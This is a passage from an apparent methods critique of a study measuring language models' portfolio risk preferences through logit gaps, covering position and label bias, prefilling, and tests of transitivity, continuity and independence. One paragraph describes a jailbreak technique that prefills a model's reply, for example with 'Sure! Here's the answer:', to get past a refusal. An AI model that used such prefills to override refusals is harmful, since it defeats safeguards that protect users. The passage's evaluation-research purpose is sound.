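Buchanan and Foster set top-p, which cuts off the least likely tokens before the draw, to 1, so that nothing is cut. At 0.95, a label with a 3% chance could disappear, and the gap between the labels would look infinite. They also drop invalid replies from the estimate and count them in the completeness score. Between 3% and 4% of the answers from the two Claude models were invalid. Dropping them is harmless if they are spread evenly over the menus, but it biases the sample if the models decline to choose more often when one portfolio is very risky.

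An interface that returns log probabilities would avoid most of this cost, and the truncated list that OpenAI returns for GPT-4o should be long enough to include two labels. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, retrieved the model's 20 most likely tokens and consistently found the answer labels among them. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports a limit of five tokens for OpenAI's interface, which would still be enough for most menus.

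*Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reading log probabilities from GPT-5.2, although a forum user got an error message for the GPT-5 series. Buchanan and Foster got first-token log probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite through Google's interface. They used these for the consistency tests, with one query per menu, but sampled 20 answers per menu to estimate β. Using log probabilities for that estimate too could have cut the number of calls from 16,000 to 800.

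### Whether the first token matches the written answer

Even an exact reading of the first token may not match what the model would write in a full reply. Two studies from 2024 measured how often this happens. The models they tested are now old, but the results explain why later researchers began prefilling the answer.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, tested six instruction-tuned models from Meta and Mistral AI on 414 survey questions about public issues. They asked each question ten times, with the options in a different order each time, and used four instructions, including one to start the answer with a single letter. A separate model, trained on hand-labelled replies, identified the option chosen in each written answer.

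For Llama 2 models, the written answer differed from the top-scoring label in 66.2% of cases with the smallest model and 13.3% with the largest. Refusals caused some of these mismatches, as the smallest model declined to answer about half the questions. On a test of academic knowledge, the mismatch rate ranged from 9.0% to 51.4%. Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatches but did not eliminate them.

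One prompt in the same study included a sample question with the answer "C". With this prompt, the largest Llama 2 model's first token favoured C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The model's written answers were spread more evenly. Buchanan and Foster's prompt avoids this problem because it shows no sample answer.

A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), found that models' first-token answers disagreed with their written answers at rates from 10.2% for a Mistral model to 56.8% for Google's Gemma 7B. Much of the disagreement came from how the models opened their replies. Llama 2 always began with a space, and Gemma usually began with the word "Answer". Reading the second or third token instead helped slightly. For the models with high disagreement, the written answers changed less than the first-token answers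 when the researchers reordered the options. *Beyond Probabilities* (2024) raises the related objection that probability-based tests may not show how well models write replies, which is what people use them for.

Later work suggests that prefilling fixes much of this. Cappelletti and colleagues tested eight open-weight models on 14 sets of multiple-choice questions, starting each reply with "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:". The average accuracy of the first-token reading rose for every model, including by 1.8 percentage points for Ministral 8B, 6.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, and 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. The prefilled readings also matched the correct answers about as well as full written replies did. The portfolio study includes both Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

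Unlike the questions in that test, a choice between two portfolios usually has no right answer. Higher accuracy shows that prefilling helps a model express what it has learned, but not that the letter matches the portfolio the model would recommend in its own words. To test this directly, researchers could remove the cue, let the model reply freely but without a long chain of reasoning, and count how often the recommended portfolio has the higher logit.

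Prefilling also changes what the researcher measures. Cappelletti and colleagues adapted it from an attack that starts the model's reply with a phrase such as "Sure! Here's the answer:" to get past a refusal. Starting the reply with "I choose Option" likewise makes it harder for a model to decline, ask about the user's savings or say that the choice depends on the user's plans. The logit gap therefore shows which portfolio the model favours when it has to pick one, though it may not pick one at all if asked the same question in an ordinary chat.

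## Separating the gamble from its position and its label

A forced choice lists one portfolio first and gives each a letter, and both the order and the letters can change the logit gap. Position bias is a tendency to choose an option because of its place in the list, and label bias is a tendency to choose it because of its letter. Neither has anything to do with return or risk, so the gap from a single menu mixes the model's preference between the portfolios with these two biases.

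Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, describe a possible cause of label bias and one of position bias. A model may favour the label "A" because that token is more common in English than "D", and it may favour the last option because that is the most recent text before the answer. When they moved the correct answer through all four positions of an exam question, some models were less likely to choose it when it was at D. D was always the last option, so, as they point out, the test can't separate the two causes.

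### Offering the same portfolio twice

The simplest way to expose these habits is a menu with two identical options. Buchanan and Foster took each of the 170 portfolios in their grid and offered it against itself. Only the order and the letter distinguish the options, so an unbiased model should give each label half of the probability. They score each menu as

$$1 - \frac{|P(A) - P(B)|}{P(A) + P(B)},$$

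which is 1 for an even split and 0 when one label has everything. A score of 0.2 means that the favoured label has 90% of the two labels' combined probability.

| Model | Average score | Average share of the favoured label | Average size of the gap (at least) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0000 | over 99.99% | 10.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.0009 | 99.96% | 7.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0144 | 99.3% | 4.9 |
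| Ministral 3 8B | 0.0876 | 96% | 3.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.2689 | 87% | 1.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.7974 | 60% | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.8364 | 58% | 0.3 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average score. The gap is a lower bound because the score falls more slowly as the gap grows, so a few very large gaps barely affect the average.

Four of the seven models put at least 95% of the probability on one slot. Buchanan and Foster report that Gemma 4 favors the second option and the other six favor the first. The closed models show the same bias. GPT-4o scored 0.009 and Claude 4.5 Haiku 0.072. Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored 0.000, meaning it gave the same letter in nearly all of its 20 answers to each menu.

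A strong habit on this test matters only if it also affects the choice between portfolios that differ. A shopper who always takes the left one of two identical tins loses nothing by it.

### Swapping the portfolios

Buchanan and Foster show every ordinary menu twice, swapping portfolios A and B the second time. For Ministral 3 8B, their fitted values are κ = 0.098, β = 0.0114 and a first-slot premium α of 0.384. The premium is the average logit advantage of the first option, whatever its content.

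For the example menu, the utility difference is −7 + 419 × 0.0114 = −2.22. Multiplying by κ gives a content gap of −0.22, a slight lean towards the 12% portfolio. Adding the premium gives the gaps that a researcher would observe:

| Layout | Option A | Option B | Content | First-slot premium | Observed gap | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5%, 10% | 12%, 20% | −0.22 | +0.38 | +0.17 | 54% |
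| Mirrored | 12%, 20% | 5%, 10% | +0.22 | +0.38 | +0.60 | 65% |

Ministral's more likely answer is A in both orders, so it would usually pick the cautious portfolio for one user and the riskier one for another, although the two users differ only in the order they typed the options. Half the difference between the observed gaps, (0.17 − 0.60)/2, is the content gap of −0.22, allowing for rounding.

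This works for any menu. Call the portfolios X and Y, and let $c$ be the part of the gap that favours X over Y. Let $b$ be the part that favours the first option whatever it contains. With X first, the gap between A and B is

$$g = c + b.$$

With Y first, the content changes sign and the bias does not:

$$g' = -c + b.$$

Half the difference, $(g - g')/2$, is the position-corrected gap $c$, and half the sum, $(g + g')/2$, is the bias $b$ on that menu. The bias must be the same in both layouts of a menu, but because the derivation uses a single menu, $b$ can be 0.1 on one menu and 3 on the next and still cancel on both. The correction doesn't use α, the average of $b$ over all menus.

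The half difference still includes any preference that moves with the portfolio from slot to slot. If a model likes round numbers and therefore leans towards a 10% return, the correction counts that preference as content. The half difference also includes any bias that depends on which portfolio comes first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first slot adds 0.5 to the gap when it holds the cautious portfolio and 0.9 when it holds the riskier one. In the example menu, the observed gaps become 0.28 and 1.12, and half their difference is −0.42, nearly twice the true content gap. With only two readings, the researcher can't tell this bias from a stronger preference for the riskier portfolio.

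Other distortions matter less. If a model gives the first option 10% more weight, so that the gap is κ(1.1$V_A$ − $V_B$), the half difference is 1.05κ($V_X$ − $V_Y$). The estimate of κ is then 5% too high, but the estimate of β is unchanged because β is a ratio.

### What a user gets

The corrected gap averages over two layouts, while a user sees only one. Ministral's content gap of −0.22 corresponds to choosing the 12% portfolio 55% of the time, but the model chooses it 65% of the time when it is listed first and 46% when it is listed second.

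Randomising the order of the options doesn't necessarily give the corrected probability either. Suppose a model has a content gap of 1 in favour of X and a first-slot bias of 3. The gap is then 4 in favour of X when X is first and 2 in favour of Y when Y is first. The model picks X 98% of the time in the first layout and 12% in the second, which averages 55%, but the corrected gap of 1 corresponds to 73%. Averaging the probabilities preserves the direction of the preference but makes it look much weaker, because the bias pushes both probabilities towards extremes where the content makes little difference.

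Buchanan and Foster have only sampled letters for the closed models, so they have no gaps to subtract. They show these models both layouts as well, but fit a single constant for the advantage of label A across all 400 menus. The constant corrects for a bias that is the same on every menu, but if the bias varies, some of it stays in the data and tends to make the model look less sensitive to return and risk than it is. Computing a separate gap for each layout from the 20 answers would avoid this, but it fails when all 20 are the same letter, which is common when biases are strong.

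### Telling the letter from the position

In every binary menu that Buchanan and Foster describe, option A comes first. Mirroring swaps the portfolios but not the letters, so $b$ contains the sum of the first position's advantage and the letter A's advantage. The correction removes both, which is enough for estimating β. Their separate sizes matter for predicting choices in another format. For example, when an assistant chooses between two funds listed by name, the letter effect is absent but the position effect may remain.

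To separate the two, a researcher can vary the order and the letters independently, which takes four layouts of each menu. Let $p$ be the advantage of being first and $l$ the advantage of the letter A over the letter B. The table shows the log odds of choosing X over Y, with invented numbers for two models that have the same content gap of −0.20:

| First in the list | Second in the list | Log odds of X over Y | Model 1 (p = 0.50, l = −0.10) | Model 2 (p = 0, l = 0.40) |
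|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, labelled A | Y, labelled B | $c + p + l$ | +0.20 | +0.20 |
| Y, labelled A | X, labelled B | $c - p - l$ | −0.60 | −0.60 |
| X, labelled B | Y, labelled A | $c + p - l$ | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Y, labelled B | X, labelled A | $c - p + l$ | −0.80 | +0.20 |

The first two rows, the ordinary menu and its mirror, are identical for the two models. Only the last two rows show that Model 1 is biased toward the first position and slightly against the letter A, while Model 2's bias depends on the letter alone.

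The average of all four rows is $c$. To get $p$, the researcher subtracts the average of the rows with Y first from the average of the rows with X first and halves the result. For Model 1, this gives (0.30 − (−0.70))/2 = 0.50. Grouping the rows by X's letter instead gives $l$.

The remaining comparison checks whether the effects simply add up. If they do, the first two rows have the same average as the last two. A difference would mean that the unusual order, B before A, changes how the model weighs the portfolios. For 680 menus, the full design takes 2,720 passes instead of 1,360. A random subset is enough if the researcher wants only the average position and letter effects.

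Existing evidence on whether position or label has the larger effect comes mostly from exam questions. *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) covers 20 models that are now old. For each answer letter, the researchers computed the model's accuracy when the correct answer had that letter, and they measured bias as the standard deviation of these accuracies. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, a large test of academic knowledge, this was 5.5 percentage points. When they shuffled the letters, so that B might come first, it was 5.1. When they removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0.

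They concluded that the letters were the main cause of the bias and that position bias was irregular. Without letters, bias remained pronounced in some models, including the 30-billion-parameter Llama. In Llama 2 70B it rose slightly on two of the three tests, which suggests that the letter and position biases had partly offset each other. Removing the letters also changes the task, since for the open models the researchers then compared the probabilities of whole written options. Those models usually became less accurate.

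Chen, Domingo and Hayes tested for label bias in a conference-style poster, *Evaluating Risk Preferences in GPT Models*. They asked models to choose between a sure amount and a gamble with the same expected value, labelled the two options F and J, and repeated each of 380 problems 50 times. GPT-3.5 Turbo leaned towards J with all three prompts, while GPT-4o showed hardly any lean. Chen and colleagues describe both the labels and the order as random, which would rule out position as the cause of the lean towards J. But all three of their sample prompts list F first. If every prompt did, the results can't separate a preference for the label J from a preference for the second option.

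Buchanan and Foster tried randomly chosen tokens as labels and found no meaningful difference. They give no figures and don't specify whether they mean α or only the estimates of risk aversion. If α was also unchanged, position would be a more likely cause than the label in these models, because there is no reason to expect the models to prefer a random token as much as the letter A. In a different task, writing multiple-choice questions, Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, found that models placed the correct answer first more often when the options had no letters. Letters may therefore reduce a position bias as well as introduce a bias of their own.

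### How often position decides the answer

The equations for $g$ and $g'$ imply that the model picks the same slot in both layouts exactly when $|b| > |c|$. The habit then determines the slot, so the portfolio the model chooses depends only on the order.

Buchanan and Foster counted how often this happens in the seven open-weight models, using 180 mirrored pairs per model for each of three types of menu. In dominance menus, one portfolio has both the higher return and the lower risk. In trade-off menus, the higher return comes with higher risk. In near-ties, the two portfolios have equal utility under the quadratic formula.

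| Menu type | Average size of the corrected gap | Same slot in both layouts |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | 6.1 | 0% |
| Trade-off | 4.2 | 14% |
| Near-tie | 1.8 | 42% |

The models' choices did not depend on position in any of the 1,260 dominance pairs. The share of trade-off pairs where position changed the choice ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 31B to 20% for Qwen 3 8B. For near-ties, it ranged from 27% for Gemma 2 9B to 59% for Llama 3.1 70B.

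An average gap of 1.8 is large for a near-tie, since it corresponds to odds of 6 to 1. Buchanan and Foster gave every model the same menus, so two portfolios with equal utility for a model with one value of β have unequal utility for a model with another. A large κ, such as Gemma 4's, also turns a small difference in utility into a large gap. Real near-ties would probably show a higher rate than 42%.

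In the main text, Buchanan and Foster write that models show the bias only when the portfolios are identical, so that it has "no economic consequence". Their counts contradict this, because a model that picks the same slot on both versions of a trade-off menu recommends different portfolios to two users facing the same choice. The evidence better supports their appendix, where they write that the bias affects behaviour when the options are close in utility.

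A weaker defence of the remark is that when the model is nearly indifferent, letting position decide loses little by the model's own standard. But for Ministral, the first slot is worth as much as 3.9 extra percentage points of expected return with R held fixed (the premium α divided by κ, or 0.384/0.098), and an investor would notice a difference of that size. Two portfolios that are nearly equal for a model with a β of 0.005 can also differ greatly in value for a user with a different risk preference, such as someone close to retirement. And a company that always lists its own fund first would benefit from the position effect on every close call.

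### A bias that changes with the menu

Since the correction works menu by menu, it doesn't matter to the estimate of β whether the bias is constant. It matters to anyone who quotes α as a property of the model. Buchanan and Foster compared α on their main menus, which have large differences in return and risk, with α on ten random samples from the same grid:

| Model | α, main menus | α, average of ten random samples | First-slot premium in points of return (main menus) |
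|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | +1.38 | +1.60 | 2.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | +0.30 | −0.99 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.57 | −0.72 | −0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.38 | +0.36 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.72 | +0.79 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | +0.12 | 4.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.59 | +0.56 | 3.6 |

The last column is α divided by κ, which converts α from logits to points of return. Llama 3.1 8B has the smallest α in logits but the largest in points of return, because its choices depend so weakly on return that it takes a large difference in return to offset even a small α.

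The position bias α of Qwen 3 8B changes sign depending on the menus. The model favours the first option on menus with big differences and the second on typical ones. The random sample that Buchanan and Foster use for their main comparison gives −0.97, and all ten samples fall between −1.06 and −0.92, so the change doesn't come from an unlucky draw. The other six models keep the same sign, but for some of them the bias also varies within the grid. When Buchanan and Foster sorted the menus into thirds by predicted difficulty, the average bias of Gemma 2 differed by 0.90 between the highest and lowest thirds, which is more than α itself. For Llama 3.1 70B the difference was only 0.07. They therefore describe α as an average that depends on the choice of menus.

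The identical-option menus are an even clearer case. Ministral's average gap there is at least 3.1, about eight times its α on ordinary menus. Gemma 4's is at least 10.6, compared with an α of 0.57. A constant premium can't produce both a model's gap on identical options and its α on ordinary menus. These models seem to favor a fixed slot when the options are identical, and to do so much less when the portfolios differ. The identical-option test therefore detects a position bias but greatly overstates its effect on ordinary choices, so subtracting its result from the gaps on other menus would overcorrect them.

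### Cheaper corrections

Mirroring a two-option menu doubles the number of queries, and trying every order of four options multiplies it by 24. Zheng and colleagues used a common shortcut that rotates the options through the positions, so that each option appears once with each letter, and then averages the resulting probabilities. With two options, this is the same as averaging over a menu and its mirror. They noticed that it flattened the models' probabilities considerably, as in the invented example above, where 73% became 55%. This is harmless when a researcher wants only the best answer, but it would distort a measurement of how strongly a model prefers that answer. Averaging logits instead of probabilities avoids this distortion.

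To save more queries, Zheng and colleagues proposed PriDe in 2023. It assumes that the probability of each letter is proportional to a prior for the letter times the model's belief about the option's content. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so for two options the log odds are $b + c$, as in the mirror correction. PriDe estimates the prior by rotating the options on a small share of the questions and averaging the results. It then divides the probabilities on the other questions by this average. With a 5% share, 680 portfolio menus would need 714 passes instead of 1,360.

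In the 2023 tests, PriDe reduced the bias with much less computation than full rotation, and priors from one academic field worked reasonably well in another. Accuracy sometimes fell slightly when the fields were far apart, and Zheng and colleagues advised re-estimating the prior in such cases. Measuring risk preferences requires a more accurate correction because the size of every gap matters. For Qwen 3 8B, subtracting the +0.30 premium measured on the main menus would leave a bias of about −1.3 on the random ones. With an open-weight model, a second pass takes so little compute that there is no reason to take this risk. With a closed model, PriDe would nearly halve the bill, but the researcher would have to check that the bias is about the same on easy and hard menus, which uses up much of the saving.

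Randomising the order or the labels, as Chen and colleagues did, takes no extra queries. It stops the bias from favouring the riskier or the safer option on average, but each answer is still biased, which adds noise. Instructions help even less. When Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order and asked it to consider them without bias, the spread on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1. Asking the model to think step by step reduced the spread only to 4.5, and didn't help on a second test.

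### Whether reasoning removes the bias

Models have become much better at reasoning since 2023, and Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, find that it now usually helps. They placed the correct answer to each MMLU question at A, B, C and D in turn and recorded the difference between the best and worst accuracy. The table gives this difference in percentage points, for prompts without worked examples:

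| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 showed more bias with reasoning, but less in its separate thinking mode, which writes a long chain of reasoning before the answer. GPT-5.2's bias rose from 2.2 to 8.1 when the prompt included five worked examples. Results in other languages were also less reassuring. With step-by-step reasoning, the difference was 20.8 points for GPT-5.2 in Chinese and 29.5 for Qwen3 32B in Arabic. Letter and position again changed together throughout.

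Buchanan and Foster found the opposite with portfolios. They asked four of their models to explain their reasoning before choosing, and α grew in size in all four:

| Model | α, direct | α, after reasoning | Points of return, direct | Points of return, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.17 | +2.63 | 4.5 | 14.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | +0.38 | +1.52 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.72 | +2.13 | 2.9 | 8.2 |
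| Qwen 3 8B | +0.30 | −1.14 | 1.0 | −1.9 |

The last two columns again divide α by κ. Reasoning raised κ in all four models, so some of the growth in α could come from a general widening of the gaps, but the premium also grew relative to the effect of return.

The two studies tested different sets of models, and small models generally had more position bias in the exam study. That can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included Qwen 3 8B. After reasoning, its accuracy in the exam study varied a little less with position, but its first-slot premium in the other study nearly quadrupled in size and changed sign.

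A more likely explanation is that the two studies measure different things. Position affects accuracy only when it overturns an answer, which requires $b$ to exceed $c$. An exam question has a right answer, and reasoning that finds it makes $c$ much larger. Suppose that $c$ is 0.3 and $b$ is 0.5 on a two-option question before reasoning. The model picks A in both layouts and is wrong in one of them. If reasoning raises $c$ to 6 and $b$ to 2, the gaps are 8 and −4, and the model is right both times. The bias is four times as large but no longer affects accuracy. A trade-off between two portfolios has no right answer, so reasoning need not increase $c$ in the same way.

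α is also hard to compare before and after reasoning. Once a model has written that the cautious portfolio suits it better, its choice of final letter is nearly settled, and the gap is large whichever portfolio the model argued for. Suppose that every gap after reasoning is either +10 or −10. If on 15% of the menus the model argues for whichever portfolio comes first, and on the rest it argues for the same portfolio in both layouts, α is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, which is about what Ministral shows. Without reasoning, Ministral already chose the same slot in both layouts on 9% of trade-offs and 43% of near-ties. Its α could therefore quadruple even if position decided no more of its choices than before. Dividing by κ doesn't fully correct for this, since a gap stuck near 10 hardly responds to an extra point of return.

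To see how reasoning affects position bias, one would compare the share of menus on which the model picks the same slot in both layouts, before and after reasoning. Buchanan and Foster report this share only for direct answers. Measuring it after reasoning takes several runs of each layout, because the same model can argue for different portfolios on different runs, and one run per layout would mix that variation with the effect of position. Buchanan and Foster also tested only four small models. They asked for the reasoning in the prompt and report no test with a built-in thinking mode switched on, the setting in which Li and colleagues found almost no position bias.

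## Testing whether the choices are consistent enough to be preferences

Correcting for position leaves one gap per menu, but the gaps across hundreds of menus may not be consistent with a single set of preferences. Buchanan and Foster test this using conditions that economists require choices to meet before describing them with a utility function. Their tests of dominance, transitivity and continuity use only the sign of the corrected gap, which shows which portfolio the model favours. Their test of independence of irrelevant alternatives uses the size of the gap.

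### Dominance

One portfolio dominates another if it has a higher expected return and lower risk. For example, a portfolio with an expected return of 12% and a standard deviation of 20% dominates one with an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 30%. A chooser who likes return and dislikes risk should always favour the dominating portfolio, a condition economists call monotonicity. All twelve models scored a perfect 1.000 on monotonicity. The seven open-weight models also scored 1.000 when Buchanan and Foster reworded the prompt in two ways.

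The test is easy because both numbers are visible and the same option is better on both. A model can pass by always choosing the higher return or always choosing the lower standard deviation, so it never has to weigh return against risk, as a risk preference requires.

A perfect score rules out strong risk seeking. With β = −0.01, the utility formula values the 12% portfolio at 17.4 and the 8% portfolio at 17.6, so a chooser with that β would take the dominated 8% portfolio. Buchanan and Foster acknowledge that this choice is not irrational.

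### Transitivity

Transitivity requires that a chooser who prefers P to Q and Q to S also prefers P to S. Suppose the portfolios are these:

| Portfolio | Expected return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| P | 4% | 10% |
| Q | 8% | 25% |
| S | 12% | 40% |

A sensible rule can break the condition. Someone who takes the higher return unless it adds more than 20 points of standard deviation picks Q over P and S over Q, because each step adds 15 points. But she picks P over S, because going from P to S adds 30. If she holds P, a trader can charge her a small fee to swap it for Q, another to swap Q for S, and a third to swap S back to P. She then holds P again and has paid three fees. Buchanan and Foster cite this "money pump" as a reason not to delegate decisions to a model with cyclic preferences.

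The model compares each of the three pairs in a separate prompt. A triad counts only if the first two comparisons form a chain, and it passes if the third agrees with that chain. The utility formula with β = 0.005 ranks Q above both P and S, so this triad would not be scored.

Scores range from 0.857 for Claude 4.5 Haiku to 1.000 for Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. Buchanan and Foster write that the lowest score is 0.957, but that is Qwen 3 8B's score, and their own table lists the lower one for Haiku. The open-weight models each received 1,080 prompts, enough for 180 triads in two layouts, so the 0.994 scored by Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B means that one triad was cyclic.

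A model that answered at random would score about 0.5, because the third comparison would agree with the chain half the time. One third of the comparisons are dominance menus, which every model gets right. The test is still harder than the dominance test, but a score of 0.95 is less impressive than it looks.

Haiku's score may partly reflect sampling noise, because it is based on 25 answers per prompt. If Haiku chose P over S 60% of the time, 50 answers across the two layouts would show a majority for S about 6% of the time, which could make a consistent chooser appear to cycle. Sampling noise can't explain cycles in the open-weight models, because their gaps come from exact logits. Those models also cycled more with other wording. Ministral's score fell from 0.994 to 0.893 with a compact prompt, and Gemma 2 9B's fell from 0.986 to 0.890 with a neutral paraphrase.

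### Continuity

Continuity means that as a portfolio changes gradually, a model's preference between it and a fixed reference portfolio should not reverse without passing through indifference. Suppose the reference has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 25%. The model should prefer the reference to a portfolio with a 4% return and a 30% standard deviation, and prefer a portfolio with 12% and 20% to the reference. If a researcher gradually changes the worse portfolio into the better one, the model should at some point be indifferent between the changing portfolio and the reference.

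Buchanan and Foster check several points along such paths, using eight points for the closed models. A path passes if the log odds are zero or negative at one point and zero or positive at another. Every model scored 1.000 with the main prompt. The only score below 1.000 with a reworded prompt was 0.975, for Llama 3.1 8B.

Passing this test is nearly automatic. Buchanan and Foster use only paths whose two ends the model ranks on opposite sides of the reference, so the gap must change sign somewhere along the path. A path fails only if the change happens between an end and the nearest tested point. A model whose gap is −5 at the first four points and +5 at the last four passes, despite a jump of 10 logits. The perfect scores therefore do not support their statement that the log odds move smoothly and monotonically along the paths. To support it, they would have to report the gaps themselves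 or the largest jump between neighbouring points.

### A third portfolio that should not matter

Independence of irrelevant alternatives means that the odds between two options stay the same when the other options change. To test it, Buchanan and Foster add a third portfolio, C, that is worse than both A and B. In the example menu (5% with 10% against 12% with 20%), C could offer 3% with 30%.

Within one prompt, softmax makes the odds of A to B depend only on their two logits. But adding C changes the prompt, and the model recomputes every logit, so softmax alone does not guarantee that these odds are independent of whether C is offered.

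Let $D$ be the log odds of A against B in the two-option menu minus the log odds in the three-option menu. The independence index is

$$I = \frac{2}{1 + e^{|D|}}.$$

If the odds of A to B are 2.7 to 1 without C and 4.5 to 1 with it, the log odds rise from 1.0 to 1.5. Then $D$ is −0.5 and the index is 0.76. The index would be 0.95 for a shift of 0.1, 0.54 for a shift of 1 and 0.09 for a shift of 3.

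The independence test is the only one of the four that penalises a change in the strength of a preference when the favourite stays the same. If A's share of the two labels' probability shifts from 99% to 95%, the model loses most of its score (the index falls to 0.32), but a test that checks only which option is the favourite would be unaffected. Buchanan and Foster call independence the weakest axiom, but its score isn't directly comparable with the other three because it is a distance and they are pass rates. A fair comparison would count how often adding C changes the favourite between A and B.

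People also violate independence, sometimes for good reasons. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) describes a population split evenly between dog lovers and cat lovers, so half choose "dog" and half choose "cat". Adding "feline" splits the cat lovers between two words for the same animal, and the odds of dog to cat rise from 1:1 to 2:1. The decoy effect is harder to defend. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) tests for it in language models with a design adapted from a 1982 marketing experiment. The extra item is worse in every respect than one of the original two, but not the other, and it draws people towards the one it is worse than. Portfolio C is worse than both A and B, so it gives a chooser little reason to change her mind about either.

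Violations matter when software compares probabilities across different lists of options. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (2026) points out that companies log the probabilities from classification services, compare them across calls and apply thresholds to them. All of these uses assume that an option's probability does not depend on which other options the caller listed.

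The problem also occurs with survey questions. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which gave models questions from the World Values Survey, includes an example about the importance of family. With "not at all important" among the options, a model might give "very important" 84% and "not very important" 7%. Removing that option might change the figures to 75% and 15%, even though it had received hardly any probability. The odds fall from 12:1 to 5:1, which corresponds to an index of 0.59.

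### The independence score depends on the model's scale

The shift $D$ is measured in logits, and one unit of utility is worth 1.48 logits in Gemma 4 31B but 0.039 in Llama 3.1 8B. The same change in how much a model values a portfolio therefore produces a much larger $D$ in Gemma. Buchanan and Foster's scores, which range from 0.122 for Gemma to 0.920 for Llama, may exaggerate how much less consistent Gemma is.

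Solving the formula for $D$ gives $|D| = \ln(2/I - 1)$, and dividing by κ converts it to points of expected return, as with the first-slot premium:

| Model | Transitivity | Independence index | Shift in logits | Shift in points of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.968 | 0.122 | 2.73 | 1.8 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.301 | 1.73 | 4.5 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.983 | 0.322 | 1.65 | 2.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.986 | 0.327 | 1.63 | 6.6 |
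| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.857 | 0.498 | 1.10 | 2.8 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.503 | 1.09 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.88 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.75 | 2.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.48 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.40 | 0.4 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.36 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.16 | 4.2 |

Buchanan and Foster do not report the last two columns, which are calculated from published averages. Because the index flattens as shifts grow, the true average shift is at least as large as the table shows, and possibly much larger for a model whose shifts vary a lot between menus, so the order in the last column is approximate. Still, the conversion reverses the comparison between Gemma 4 and Llama 3.1 8B. Adding a worse portfolio changes Gemma's valuation by the equivalent of 1.8 points of return, and Llama's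 by 4.2.

On the example menu, Gemma's estimated parameters give the 12% portfolio a lead of about 7.6 logits, so a shift of 2.7 leaves Gemma choosing it nearly every time. Llama's gap is only 0.12, so C can change which portfolio it favours with a shift of just 0.16. Llama's odds barely change, which gives it the best independence score, but only because it chooses almost at random to begin with.

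Both units are valid. Logits measure how much the odds of an answer will change, and points of return measure how much the model's valuation changes relative to its own sensitivity to return. The sign-based tests avoid the problem because multiplying every gap by the same positive number doesn't change their scores. Temperature also affects the index. Sampling Gemma at temperature 2 would halve the log odds of its answers and raise its score from 0.12 to about 0.41. The index fell when Buchanan and Foster trained copies of one model to have a larger κ.

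The paper reports that the independence scores vary strongly with the scores for identical options, and suggests that sensitivity to position makes a model's odds more likely to change when options are added. The shared scale could also produce this association. The two indices have the same form and both fall as logits grow, so a model with a large κ tends to score low on both even if the underlying problems are unrelated. The association is also weak, with a correlation of about 0.24 across all twelve models. Gemma 2 scores 0.80 for identical options and 0.33 for independence, while Gemini scores 0.00 and 0.80.

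Sampling also lowers the closed models' independence scores. When a model is indifferent between two options, the log odds estimated from 50 answers have a standard error of about 0.28. The noise from comparing two such estimates would lower a perfect score to about 0.85. Gemini, the only closed model whose independence score comes from log probabilities, has the highest score of the five. But noise of this size can't explain GPT-4o's score of 0.301.

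An ordinal utility only ranks options, while the differences between values in a cardinal utility are also meaningful. The models' rankings always pass the dominance test and mostly pass the transitivity test, but adding an irrelevant portfolio changes the size of the logit gap in every model. The logit gap is therefore better evidence for an ordinal utility than for a cardinal one.

### Consistency across other choices

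Two other studies test consistency more broadly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 models forced choices between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting Earth. They asked each question ten times in both orders and combined the answers into a probability that the model prefers one outcome to the other. Five of the 23 models are also in the portfolio study.

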